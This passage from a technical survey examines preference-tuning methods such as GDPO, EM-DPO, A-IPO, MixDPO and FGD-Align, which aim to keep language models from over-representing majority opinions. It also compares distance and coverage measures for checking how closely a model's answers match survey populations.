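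GDPO therefore relies on the developer to supply the share of people who hold each view, rather than working it out from comparisons. When Yao and colleagues trained with each loss separately, the calibration loss moved the beliefs much closer to the target, but the preference loss did not calibrate them. Any comparison with DPO has to account for the fact that DPO never receives the target shares.

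The beliefs must also be listed before training starts. The six tokens cover 373 survey options, so "fairly strong", "next 20 years" and "keep troops in Iraq" all share token 4. For prompts with no answer options, Yao and colleagues suggest classifying the position a text takes (stance detection) or treating the beliefs as hidden variables.

They also tried extracting beliefs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o wrote statements that could explain the choices in 300 random pairs, and GPT-4 condensed them into 23 statements in seven categories. For example, an annotator who preferred a reply that discouraged robbing a casino would count as agreeing with "Do not promote illegal, harmful, or unethical activities". Almost everyone would accept many of the 23 statements, such as the one calling for accurate and relevant information, so disagreement over a pair may have more to do with how a principle applies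 than with whether people accept it. Combining all the examples that involve one statement would also give an overall level of agreement, but GDPO needs the shares for each prompt.

Finally, each group needs its own model. The target depends only on the prompt, so a developer who wants to represent the United States, Pakistan and South Africa has to train three models. A single model trained on data from all three countries would learn their blended shares, which might not match any of them.

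### Finding hidden groups from people's choices

Chidambaram and colleagues do without belief labels and group labels. In EM-DPO, their expectation-maximisation version of DPO, each annotator belongs to one of $K$ hidden types, and each type has its own copy of the model. Training alternates between two steps:

- Estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, from how well that type's model predicts all of the annotator's choices.
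- Train every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each one by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type.

If $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$, and $P_k$ is the probability that its model gives to a choice, the estimate for annotator $i$ is

$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})}.$$

The new $\eta_k$ is the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over all annotators. Suppose there are two equally common types, and one model assigns a probability of 70% to each of a person's choices while the other assigns 40%. After one comparison, the probability that the person belongs to the better-fitting type is 64%. After five comparisons known to come from the same person, it is 94%.

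The method assumes that the number of types is finite and that the prompts people see do not depend on their type. The outcome can depend on where training starts, so Chidambaram and colleagues start from a simpler clustering of the annotators. They chose four types using a validation set.

The EM-DPO experiment used Mistral-7B and 1,500 simulated annotators from four countries, each answering 32 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. For each country, the table shows plain DPO and whichever of the four EM-DPO models had the highest margin. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer had the higher implied score.

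| Country | Margin, DPO | Margin, EM-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, EM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.61 | 0.85 | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Indonesia | 1.14 | 1.47 | 73.2% | 71.5% |
| Mexico | 1.19 | 1.56 | 75.4% | 74.7% |
| Pakistan | 1.19 | 1.62 | 75.4% | 76.7% |

The margins rose in every country, but accuracy improved in only two. Choosing the best of four models also gives EM-DPO an advantage on margins. A harder test used three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one choice per person. When people chose among three phrases, EM-DPO's accuracy was 58.4% for each of the opposed personalities. When they chose between two, it was 51.5% and 55.0%, close to guessing, as the proof about binary comparisons suggests. Models trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached 76.0% and 77.3%.

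Since a developer may not know a new user's type, Chidambaram and colleagues also train a single policy from the four models. They define a type's regret as the reward it loses by using this policy instead of its own model, and they minimise the largest regret. On the survey data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for plain DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the four models at random.

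This protects the worst-off type but does not aim for proportional answers. Picking a model for each reply with probability proportional to $\eta_k$ would come closer, although it would still lose disagreement within a type. In the Mexican survey data, 84% supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. With β at 0.1, the value used in the experiment, the optimal model trained on those answers would almost never express opposition.

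### Inferring intent from the prompt

Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, look for the missing information in the prompt. A language model breaks the prompt into smaller questions, and the system retrieves related Wikipedia passages and discards statements that fail a fact check. BERT, a small language model often used for classification, then predicts the user's intent from a fixed list. The model that writes the answer receives this intent, and the reward margin gains a term for how well each answer matches it:

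$$R' = R + \lambda\big[\mathrm{sim}(y_c,I) - \mathrm{sim}(y_r,I)\big],$$

where $I$ is the intent, sim measures similarity and λ sets the weight.

In one of their examples, the question is which drink most likely caused Ali Khalid's fatty liver disease. The clues the system lists for the name include "Muslim" and "Middle-East", which presumably count against alcohol. A name is weak evidence of what someone drinks, and Wang and colleagues warn that faulty inferences could amplify stereotypes.

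A-IPO still needs labels. Its classifier learns from the 231 categories of intent in its main dataset, REAL-PREF, which contains 7,303 examples written by GPT-4 and checked by people. A-IPO also assumes that the prompt contains clues to what the user wants. The question about the EU contains no clues about who is asking, so A-IPO could not infer the 56% and 24% shares from it.

On REAL-PREF, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers. When GPT-2 Large was the model being tuned, A-IPO won 68.1% of the comparisons, GDPO 61.8% and DPO 58.6%. With Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 41.6%, 38.9% and 31.9%. The 24.8-point gain in the paper's abstract is relative to untuned GPT-2 Large. Replacing the predicted intent with a fixed average reduced A-IPO's win rate with GPT-2 to 58.4%, and removing only the similarity term reduced it to 62.1%.

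Wang and colleagues also prove that the similarity term increases the margin whenever the chosen answer fits the intent better. The proof is correct, but for a given pair of training answers, the similarity scores do not depend on the policy's probabilities. $R'$ can therefore be larger than $R$ without the policy favouring the chosen answer any more than before.

A-IPO was also tested on an adapted version of GlobalOpinionQA, but with the most popular option marked as the preferred answer to every question. With GPT-2 Large, GPT-4 judged 77.8% of A-IPO's replies consistent with the intended opinion, compared with 70.7% for GDPO and 70.1% for DPO. A model that always gave the majority view would do very well on this test.

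### Letting the strength of preference vary

DPO uses one β for every pair, which amounts to assuming that everyone's choices respond equally sharply to differences in quality. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace it with a distribution, an idea from the mixed logit models that economists use to study consumer choice. The loss for a pair averages the predicted probability over possible values of β:

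$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\Big[\sigma\big(\beta[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

Training adjusts the distribution along with the model and needs no group labels. Imai and colleagues tried a LogNormal distribution, which they approximated with 16 random draws per update, and a Gamma distribution, for which they derived a formula. Training took 2% longer than DPO with the LogNormal distribution and 10% longer with the Gamma.

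Suppose β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which averages 0.1. For a pair on which the model strongly favours the rejected response, with $s(y_c)-s(y_r)$ at −30, the update is less than a sixth as large as with a fixed β of 0.1. The smaller update helps if the label was careless or the preference weak, but if the pair came from a minority with a firm view, it reduces that minority's influence.

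The sharpening also remains. With a 60/40 split, the loss is lowest when the averaged probability is 60%. Starting from an even reference, the best policy then gives the majority answer 98.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% when β is fixed at 0.1. Spreading β out around the same average always requires a somewhat larger shift in the policy, because σ flattens as its input grows. Training can also change the average, so the result in practice could be more or less sharp.

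Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality. It does not represent groups that want opposite answers.

The evaluation used HH-RLHF and PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by more than 1,500 people with varied backgrounds and values. GPT-4 Turbo compared each newly trained model's answers with those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the newly trained model.

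| Method | PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.1% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 71.6% |
| MixDPO, LogNormal | 59.6% | 67.6% | 71.7% | 73.8% |
| MixDPO, Gamma | 62.3% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 54.9% |

The gains on PRISM were statistically significant only for Pythia, and the Gamma version did significantly worse than DPO on HH-RLHF with both models. On PRISM with Pythia, MixDPO also raised the average preference margin when every demographic group was weighted equally. The learned spread of β shrank quickly on HH-RLHF and stayed wider on PRISM. Imai and colleagues interpret this spread as a measure of how much preferences vary within a dataset, but inconsistent labelling could also widen it.

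### Turning several ratings into a soft label

Where several people have rated the same pair, a developer can train on the strength of their agreement. Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, convert each rating into three numbers for its low, central and high values. "A is slightly better", for example, becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. They combine the ratings for each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and then combine the criteria, giving more weight to those on which the annotators agree. The result is a single number μ between 0 and 1, which enters the loss as a soft label:

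$$-\mu\log\sigma(R) - (1-\mu)\log\sigma(-R).$$

Unlike a majority vote, a soft label distinguishes a narrow lead from near-unanimity. But the soft-label loss has the same form as the average DPO loss for a population in which a share μ prefers the chosen answer, so it sharpens preferences by the same amount. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, a soft label of 0.6 again leads the trained model to favour the chosen answer over the other with 98.3% probability.

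The method of combining ratings also gives isolated dissenters little weight. It sorts annotators by how close they are to the consensus and gives most of the weight to those in the middle of that order. In the standard form of this weighting, with the published settings, the least typical of five annotators gets about 4% of the weight. If four people think A is slightly better and the fifth thinks B is clearly better, μ is about 0.68, compared with 0.58 for a plain average.

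Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Multipref, in which annotators disagree on 39% of the pairs. On 200 test pairs with high agreement, FGD-Align predicted the preferred answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for DPO trained on majority votes. It also distinguished contested pairs from clear ones better, scoring 0.812 to DPO's 0.751, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

On 200 pairs with high disagreement, the models were scored on how close their predicted preference probabilities were to 0.5. FGD-Align scored 0.921 and DPO 0.900, but the original model scored 0.920 before any preference training. This measure treats every contested pair as an even split, so a model that correctly predicted a 70/30 split would lose marks. On prompts where annotators disagreed, the entropy of the generated answers was 6.87 for FGD-Align, 5.75 for DPO and 6.66 for the original model.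 Greater variety in wording could produce the same difference, so the entropy figures do not show that FGD-Align expressed more minority views.

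## Measuring the gap between a model's answers and a population's

Researchers test whether a model over-represents the majority by comparing the distribution of its answers with that of a population's answers. They must choose the population, a way of reading the model's distribution and a measure of distance. Each choice can affect the result, and some can change which of two models looks more representative.

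### Choosing the target

The example is again the survey question on the European Union and climate change. Of the respondents, 6% answered "very good job", 56% "somewhat good job", 24% "somewhat bad job" and 8% "very bad job", and 6% did not know or refused to answer.

It isn't obvious whether a model should reproduce that last 6%. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models' answers with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew Research survey questions. They excluded refusals from the main comparison and looked at refusal rates separately. Excluding refusals from the EU question would raise the share for "somewhat good job" from 56% to 60%.

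The people who answer a survey rarely match the population exactly, so pollsters weight their answers. Suppose older people make up 30% of a country but 15% of those who respond, and 40% of older people and 20% of younger people hold a critical view. The critical share is 23% in the raw answers and 26% after weighting. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, used Pew's weights when they compared models with opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories. Pew had published the questions only in English, so they had to translate them back into local languages, and the models may have seen slightly different wording from the respondents.

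Some studies use another model as the reference. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) asked eight families of models for solutions to climate change and compared how often each of 48 topics came up before and after post-training. This isolates the effect of post-training, since both versions get the same prompts. But if the original model already underrepresented a view that many people hold, the comparison would not reveal it.

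Matching a population is the wrong aim for many questions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, give the example of vaccination, where attitudes vary widely even when the medical evidence is clear. A model that helps a health agency anticipate public reaction should reproduce those attitudes, but a model that answers a question about safety should follow the evidence. Matching is also the wrong aim when a model advises one person. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model can match a population closely and still give that person an unsuitable answer. Someone who asks whether to accept a job, for example, does not want a reply drawn at random from what other people would do.

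Santurkar and colleagues describe their measures as probes for understanding a model, and warn developers against optimising them indiscriminately. A model cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. A tool for public deliberation might intentionally give neglected views more space than their share of the population, which could put its answers far from the survey responses.

### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance

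Let $P$ be the population's distribution and $Q$ the model's. The simplest measure is total variation:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

Total variation equals the share of the model's answers that would have to change for their distribution to match the population's. A model that always answers "somewhat good job" has a total variation of 0.44, because 44% of its answers would have to change. A model that gives each of the five options 20% of the time has a total variation of 0.40.

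Most of the work on matching opinion distributions uses Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence or its square root. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The KL divergence of the population relative to the model that always gives one answer would be infinite, because that model never gives four of the options people chose. The midpoint includes every option that appears in either the population's or the model's answers, so JS divergence is always finite, and it is also symmetric.

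For the model that always gives "somewhat good job", the midpoint is 3%, 78%, 12%, 4% and 3%. With natural logarithms, the population's KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.119 and the model's is 0.248, so the JS divergence is 0.184. The JS *distance* is the square root of the divergence, 0.429. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0.265 and the distance is 0.515.

| Measure | Always "somewhat good job" | Every option equally often |
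|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.440 | 0.400 |
| JS divergence, natural logarithm | 0.184 | 0.098 |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0.265 | 0.142 |
| JS distance, natural logarithm | 0.429 | 0.314 |
| JS distance, base 2 | 0.515 | 0.377 |

JSD can stand for either the divergence or the distance, so a paper has to state which one it reports and which logarithm it used. Otherwise a reader could compare a base-2 divergence of 0.265 for the first model with a natural-log distance of 0.314 for the second and conclude that the first is closer to the population, when every row of the table shows that the second is closer. The largest possible distance is 1 with base 2 and 0.83 with natural logarithms. Yao and colleagues specify the distance, but their main text does not give the base. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods within their paper, because switching from natural logarithms to base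 2 multiplies every distance by about 1.2.

For comparison, Yao and colleagues also calculate the distance for several artificial distributions, including one that always gives the majority belief, one that gives every belief equally often, and two that move 5 or 10 percentage points from the most common belief to the least common. On the EU question, moving 5 points from "somewhat good" to "very good" gives a natural-log JS distance of 0.07, and moving 10 points gives 0.12.

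### Taking the order of answers into account

Total variation and JS distance treat the options as unrelated categories. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" would get the same score as one that always answers "not at all", although "a fair amount" is much closer to "a great deal".

They use the Wasserstein distance instead, also known as the earth mover's distance. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving an answer to the next option on the scale counts as one step. For $N$ ordered options,

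$$W(P,Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\big|F_P(i)-F_Q(i)\big|,$$

where $F(i)$ is the share of answers at option $i$ or earlier. Their representativeness score turns this into a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for a perfect match, and averages it over the set of questions $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{S}}\left(1-\frac{W(P_q,Q_q)}{N_q-1}\right).$$

"Don't know" has no place on the scale, so the EU question has four ordered options, with shares of 6.4%, 59.6%, 25.5% and 8.5%. To match a model that always gives "somewhat good job", the first and third groups have to move one step and the fourth has to move two. The average is 0.49 steps per person. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.84.

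A model that gives the four options equally often scores 0.83, which puts it slightly behind the model that always gives the majority view. The ranking has reversed because "somewhat good job" lies near the middle of public opinion, so most people are at most one step away from it. Dropping the "don't know" answers did not cause the reversal, since total variation on the same four options still favours the even spread, with a distance of 0.35 against 0.40 for the majority-only model.

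A model can therefore have a good representativeness score and still show severe majority-view bias. The scores also fall in a narrow range in practice, with the nine models scoring between 0.66 and 0.83 in the published results by income and political ideology. Santurkar and colleagues also checked for the bias more directly. They sharpened each group's distribution until it was concentrated on the group's most common answer, and tested whether a model was closer to the real distribution or the sharpened one. Sharpening raises the shares to a power and rescales them, which is what the exponent $1/\beta$ does to a population's preferences in the ideal case of DPO.

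Wasserstein distance assumes that the steps between adjacent options are equally large, and it makes little sense for options with no natural order, such as a list of countries. Wu and colleagues use JS distance as their main measure because it applies to every question. They also report a normalised earth mover's distance, and a hybrid that uses earth mover's distance only for questions with ordered options. They reached the same conclusions with all three measures.

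### What an average distance can hide

A small distance can conceal the complete loss of a minority view. Suppose a model matches the EU survey except that it never answers "very bad job" and answers "somewhat bad job" 32% of the time instead of 24%. Its total variation distance from the survey is 0.08. The distance would be the same if the model kept every answer but moved 8 points from "somewhat bad job" to "somewhat good job". JS distance is 0.17 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. But it would also be 0.17 if the model kept every answer and moved 17 points from "somewhat bad job" to "somewhat good job", leaving "somewhat bad job" at 7%. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how a model treats uncommon answers alongside the overall distance.

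Errors for different groups can also cancel out. In Wu and Bodhwani's invented example, two equal groups split 80/20 and 20/80. A model that swaps the two groups' answers has a total variation distance of 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each group. The error shows up in both the average distance across groups and the distance for the worst-served group. Comparisons between countries can also mislead, because a model can be fairly close to each country while making the countries look more alike than they are.

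Survey figures have sampling error, which grows as respondents are divided into smaller groups. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the 8% figure for "very bad job" has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. In a subgroup of 50, the margin is about 8 points, as large as the figure itself. Even a model that matched the true distribution exactly would have an average total variation distance of about 0.02 from a survey of 1,000 people and 0.09 from a survey of 50. If two methods differ by 0.03 on a group of 50, one question isn't enough to tell which is better, although averaging over many questions helps.

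### Three ways to read a model's distribution

With multiple-choice questions, a quick and precise method is to read the probability that the model assigns to each option's letter as the next token. Santurkar and colleagues ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letters' probabilities to add up to one. Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. This estimates the same distribution if the model answers with a letter and the sampling temperature is 1, and it also works for free text. A third method is to ask the model to state the percentage for each option.

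Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared option probabilities, percentages stated by the model, and sequences of 30 answers that the model writes in one reply. They first told a model how likely a biased coin was to come up heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the odds given in the prompt, but the sequences of 30 flips and the stated percentages were much closer.

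They then asked five models to represent particular groups, such as Republicans or the people of one country. The questions came from two opinion surveys and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers for the three models they tested with every method. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.363.

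| Model | Stated percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Option probabilities | Option probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

GPT-4 was the worst of the three models when judged by its option probabilities, doing much worse than an even spread, but the best when judged by the percentages it stated. Temperature scaling, which flattens the probabilities without changing their order, halved GPT-4's error, so much of that error must have come from putting too much probability on too few options. Llama 3's error barely changed, so it may have favoured the wrong options.

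The sequences also have sampling error, whatever the model, because 30 answers only roughly approximate a distribution. Meister and colleagues estimate that 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would differ from it by an average total variation of 0.115. On the EU question, the figure is about 0.12, and 30 draws would have an 8% chance of containing no "very bad job" answers. With 1,000 draws, the average error falls to 0.02. A sequence also differs from 30 separate conversations because the model can balance new answers against earlier ones.

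Meister and colleagues conclude that option probabilities underestimate how well models can represent groups, and they recommend the alternatives. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages for this reason. Stated percentages are a sensible choice for predicting survey results, though even here the standard is modest. People who guessed groups' answers in two of the datasets had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4.

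However, stated percentages are a poor test of majority-view bias. A model could correctly report that 56% of people think the EU has done somewhat well and 24% somewhat badly, and still give every user the favourable answer. Option probabilities or separately sampled answers are closer to what a study of DPO needs to measure, because the bias is in the answers a model gives. The concentration of those probabilities or answers on one option may be the effect under investigation.

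Sampling temperature also affects the measured distribution. A temperature of 0.1 turns a 60/40 split into 98/2, the same sharpening that DPO produces in the ideal case when β is 0.1. Wu and colleagues report a temperature of 0.1 for first-token probabilities. If they applied it before recording each distribution, a single prompt would make the model look nearly certain. Their method averages the distributions from many generated perspectives, which would spread the answers out again, so part of its advantage over a single prompt could come from averaging alone.

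### The order and wording of the options

A model may choose a letter because of its position in the list rather than the opinion written there. Suppose a model always picks the second option. With the EU options in their usual order, it looks like a model that always gives the majority view, and its natural-log JS distance is 0.429. When the options are shuffled many times and the results averaged, it gives each opinion 20% of the time and the distance falls to 0.314, but neither figure measures the model's opinions. Meister and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that models' answers varied differently from people's once answer-order bias was taken into account.

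Shuffling the answer options disrupts ordered scales, which people normally see with "very good" at one end and "very bad" at the other. Santurkar and colleagues kept the survey's order for their main results, and their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with shuffled options and different prompt templates. However, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, as cited by Shankar and colleagues, reported that alignment scores can reverse entirely depending on the prompt format and the questions selected.

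A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it writes in ordinary conversation. Meister and colleagues cite research in which models expressed different opinions in free text, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their own results apply to free text.

### Measuring opinions in written replies

For GDPO, Yao and colleagues measure the JS distance between the belief token's probabilities and the survey. They then use three further scores to check whether the token, its description and the reply agree with one another. For $N$ test prompts, with predicted token $\hat b_0$, description $\hat b_{1:}$ and reply $\hat y$, these are

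$$\mathrm{CBC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\hat b_{0,i}=\mathrm{map}(\hat b_{1:,i})\big],$$

$$\mathrm{BPC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i\text{ contains }\hat b_i\big],\qquad \mathrm{RS}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathrm{sim}(\hat y_i,y_i).$$

*Class-belief consistency* (CBC) is the share of outputs in which the description matches the token according to the map, the fixed table that assigns each survey option to a token. On the EU question, for example, token 4 followed by "somewhat good job" counts as consistent. *Belief-preference consistency* (BPC) is the share of outputs in which the reply expresses the predicted belief, as judged by GPT-4o. *Response similarity* (RS) compares the reply with a reference reply that expresses the same belief. It measures the angle between the two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

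A model that always gave the majority view could get perfect results on all three scores. It would predict token 4, describe it as "somewhat good job" and write a mildly favourable reply that closely resembled the reference. Only the JS distance would reveal the problem. These scores are still necessary, because the JS distance measures only the tokens and not the text that users read.

Suppose a model's token probabilities match the EU survey exactly, but only 60% of its replies express the predicted belief, and the others express mild approval instead. The natural-log JS distance from the survey is zero for the tokens but 0.13 for the replies, where mild approval rises from 56% to 74% and strong criticism falls from 8% to 5%. A consistency score of 0.6 is realistic, since GDPO's scores in the experiments on world issues ranged from 0.47 to 0.63. The score doesn't show which views the other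 replies express, so the distribution of opinions in the text remains unknown. Classifying the replies without looking at the tokens would measure that distribution.

Response similarity also has problems. Yao and colleagues describe the references as human-written, but GPT-3.5 generated the replies in their synthetic dataset, so a high score there partly reflects a resemblance to GPT-3.5's style. Embeddings also tend to place texts on the same subject close together even when they take opposite sides. The team dropped the measure for film reviews because individual writing styles vary so much.

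Measurement is also difficult because one reply can contain several opinions. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the apparent loss of diversity after tuning comes from the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful text, and from longer answers that combine views the original model would have given separately. If a model answered the EU question a hundred times with the same balanced summary, and a classifier had to assign each reply to one option, all hundred might count as "somewhat good job". The model would then get the same distance as one that always gave that answer without mentioning criticism.

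### Using a model as the judge

Belief-preference consistency depends on how GPT-4o interprets the replies. A judge model can misread an unfamiliar view, or credit fluent text that doesn't express the opinion. If it is worse at recognising minority opinions, its errors will distort the comparison between majority and minority views. Shankar and colleagues cite research suggesting that when language models label hate speech, they may miss more of it when it targets minorities.

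The usual safeguard is to check a sample by hand. Peter and colleagues annotated 195 outputs before using GPT-5 mini to extract climate solutions from the rest. The model found 94% of the solutions they had marked, compared with 70% for Llama 3.1 70B. They also checked that the solutions it missed did not belong mostly to a single topic.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a person would feel that a reply represented their view. They gave Gemini what the person had written about the question and the person's ratings of other models' replies. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from using the average of the person's other ratings as the prediction.

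Their main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between eight models' scores based on human ratings and those based on Gemini's predictions. But they obtained it by replacing human ratings with predictions for one model at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking were still based on human ratings. Ranking the eight predicted scores directly against the eight human ones gives a correlation of only 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh on human ratings and first on Gemini's predictions. The human scores were close together, between 0.22 and 0.36, so modest errors were enough to reorder the models.

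### Coverage and validity

Overton pluralism asks whether a reply sets out the range of reasonable views, so frequencies are not the right test. If $\mathcal O_H$ is the set of views that people support and $\mathcal O_M$ the set that appears in the model's reply, Wu and Bodhwani define

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|\mathcal O_M\cap\mathcal O_H|}{|\mathcal O_H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|\mathcal O_M\cap\mathcal O_H|}{|\mathcal O_M|}.$$

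Suppose a reply to the EU question presents mild approval, mild criticism and a third view that nobody in the population holds. Its coverage is 0.5 because it includes two of the four views in the survey, and its validity is 0.67 because two of its three views are held by people in the population. If only coverage were measured, a model could improve its score by listing as many positions as possible.

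Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench to measure coverage, using responses from 1,208 Americans recruited to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' replies represented their view, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating of it is at least 4 out of 5, and the OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints covered.

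This rule is stricter than the formal definition in the same paper, which requires only that a majority of the people who hold a view feel represented. If four people rate a reply 5 and two rate it 1, two-thirds feel fully represented, but the average is 3.7, so the view counts as missing. OvertonBench also has no measure of validity, so it does not directly penalise a reply for including views that nobody holds.

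The eight models covered 39% of viewpoints on average. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. On a question about gun control with six viewpoints, a reply that covered only the two held by about 61% and about 5% of participants would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them.

A model can raise its weighted score by concentrating on the majority. A model that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question would have a weighted score of 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models, but an unweighted score of only 0.169. A study of minority views therefore needs the unweighted score. The seven models that scored below 0.524 often failed to satisfy the largest group too, so low coverage does not always mean a bias towards the majority. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who hold the same view may disagree about whether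 a reply represents it.

Coverage depends on how finely researchers divide opinions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares model-written reviews with human ones by their aspects, meaning the topics that reviewers discuss, and by their perspectives, which *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes as clusters of the combinations of aspects found in whole reviews. Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the human aspect clusters when it wrote as a variety of personas, but coverage of perspectives was considerably lower for all models. A model can thus mention nearly every topic that people mention without reproducing how individuals combine them.

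*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* introduced another framework, PluralEval, which breaks free-form answers from a crowd into separate claims and checks how many a model's reply covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, so a benchmark of neutral questions would overestimate the range of views that some users see.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threshold for how large a group must be before leaving it out counts as a failure. The paper ranks language models by users' preferences, but its test applies to any shortlist. A list of $k$ items is *locally stable* if there is no item outside it that more than $1/k$ of the population prefers to everything on it. In one example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley–Terry scores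 put a, b and c on top, but this three-item list fails the test because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. The standard protects large minorities without requiring a place for every rare view.

### Movement towards a group's answers

Steerable pluralism requires a comparison between the model's usual answers and its answers when asked to represent a group. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring

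$$\Delta_g = D(Q_0,P_g)-D(Q_g,P_g),$$

where $P_g$ is the group's distribution, $Q_0$ and $Q_g$ are the model's distributions without and with the instruction, and $D$ is any of the distances above. A positive value means that the instruction brought the model closer to the group.

Suppose 2% of a group of critics would call the EU's response very good, 28% somewhat good, 40% somewhat bad and 24% very bad, with 6% undecided. A model that always answers "somewhat good job" by default has a total variation distance of 0.72 from this group. If the instruction makes it always answer "somewhat bad job", the distance falls to 0.60, an improvement of 0.12. If the instruction makes it always answer "very bad job", the distance rises to 0.76. The instruction changes every answer in both cases, but in the second it moves the model further from the group it is supposed to represent. Even in the first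 case, the model's answer differs from those of 60% of the group, so the final distance matters as well as the change.

Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer models towards a demographic group's opinions on 500 contentious questions. They gave the model a person's answer to a demographic question, a short self-description, or a request to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question, they kept whichever instruction brought the model closest to the group. This makes steering look better than it would in practice, because a user who doesn't know the group's answers can't choose the best instruction for each question. Keeping the best result would also raise the average even if the three differed only by chance. Despite this advantage, the improvements were modest, and the models still represented some groups better than others.

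Meister and colleagues asked people and language models to represent a group, with and without the group's real answers to five similar questions. These examples helped people and every model except GPT-3.5. Without them, models exaggerated how much Democrats like to read. On average, they gave a 25% probability that a Democrat would be very likely to read a given book and a 13% probability that they would be very unlikely to, while the real figures were 12% and 33%. The examples greatly reduced this error, but they require survey data from the group. To catch such stereotypes, Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a faithful model should answer these in nearly the same way whichever group it represents.

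## Experiments on synthetic opinions about world issues

In their first experiment, Yao and colleagues trained models on survey opinions, so they knew how often each opinion should appear. With the larger of their two models and data from the United States, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produced opinions in proportions fairly close to the survey's. DPO moved the proportions much further from the survey's, while GDPO brought them closer than SFT had.

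### From survey answers to preference pairs

The questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey and gives the share of people in each country who chose each option. The processed version that Wu and colleagues used has 2,088 questions and 28,763 question-country pairs. Yao and colleagues used three countries, the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, and treated each as a separate population.

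GPT-3.5 turned the survey items into dialogues by rephrasing each question in conversational form and writing a reply for each answer option. In their conference presentation, Yao and colleagues show a question about what it means for a country to have products from around the world. The reply for "somewhat good" calls the variety a sign of growth. The reply for "somewhat bad" says that there are pros and cons, that the products are nice to have, and that people should support the local economy. Someone who read only the second reply might well take it for mild approval. This ambiguity may be one reason GPT-4o found the predicted belief in only 47% to 63% of GDPO's replies.

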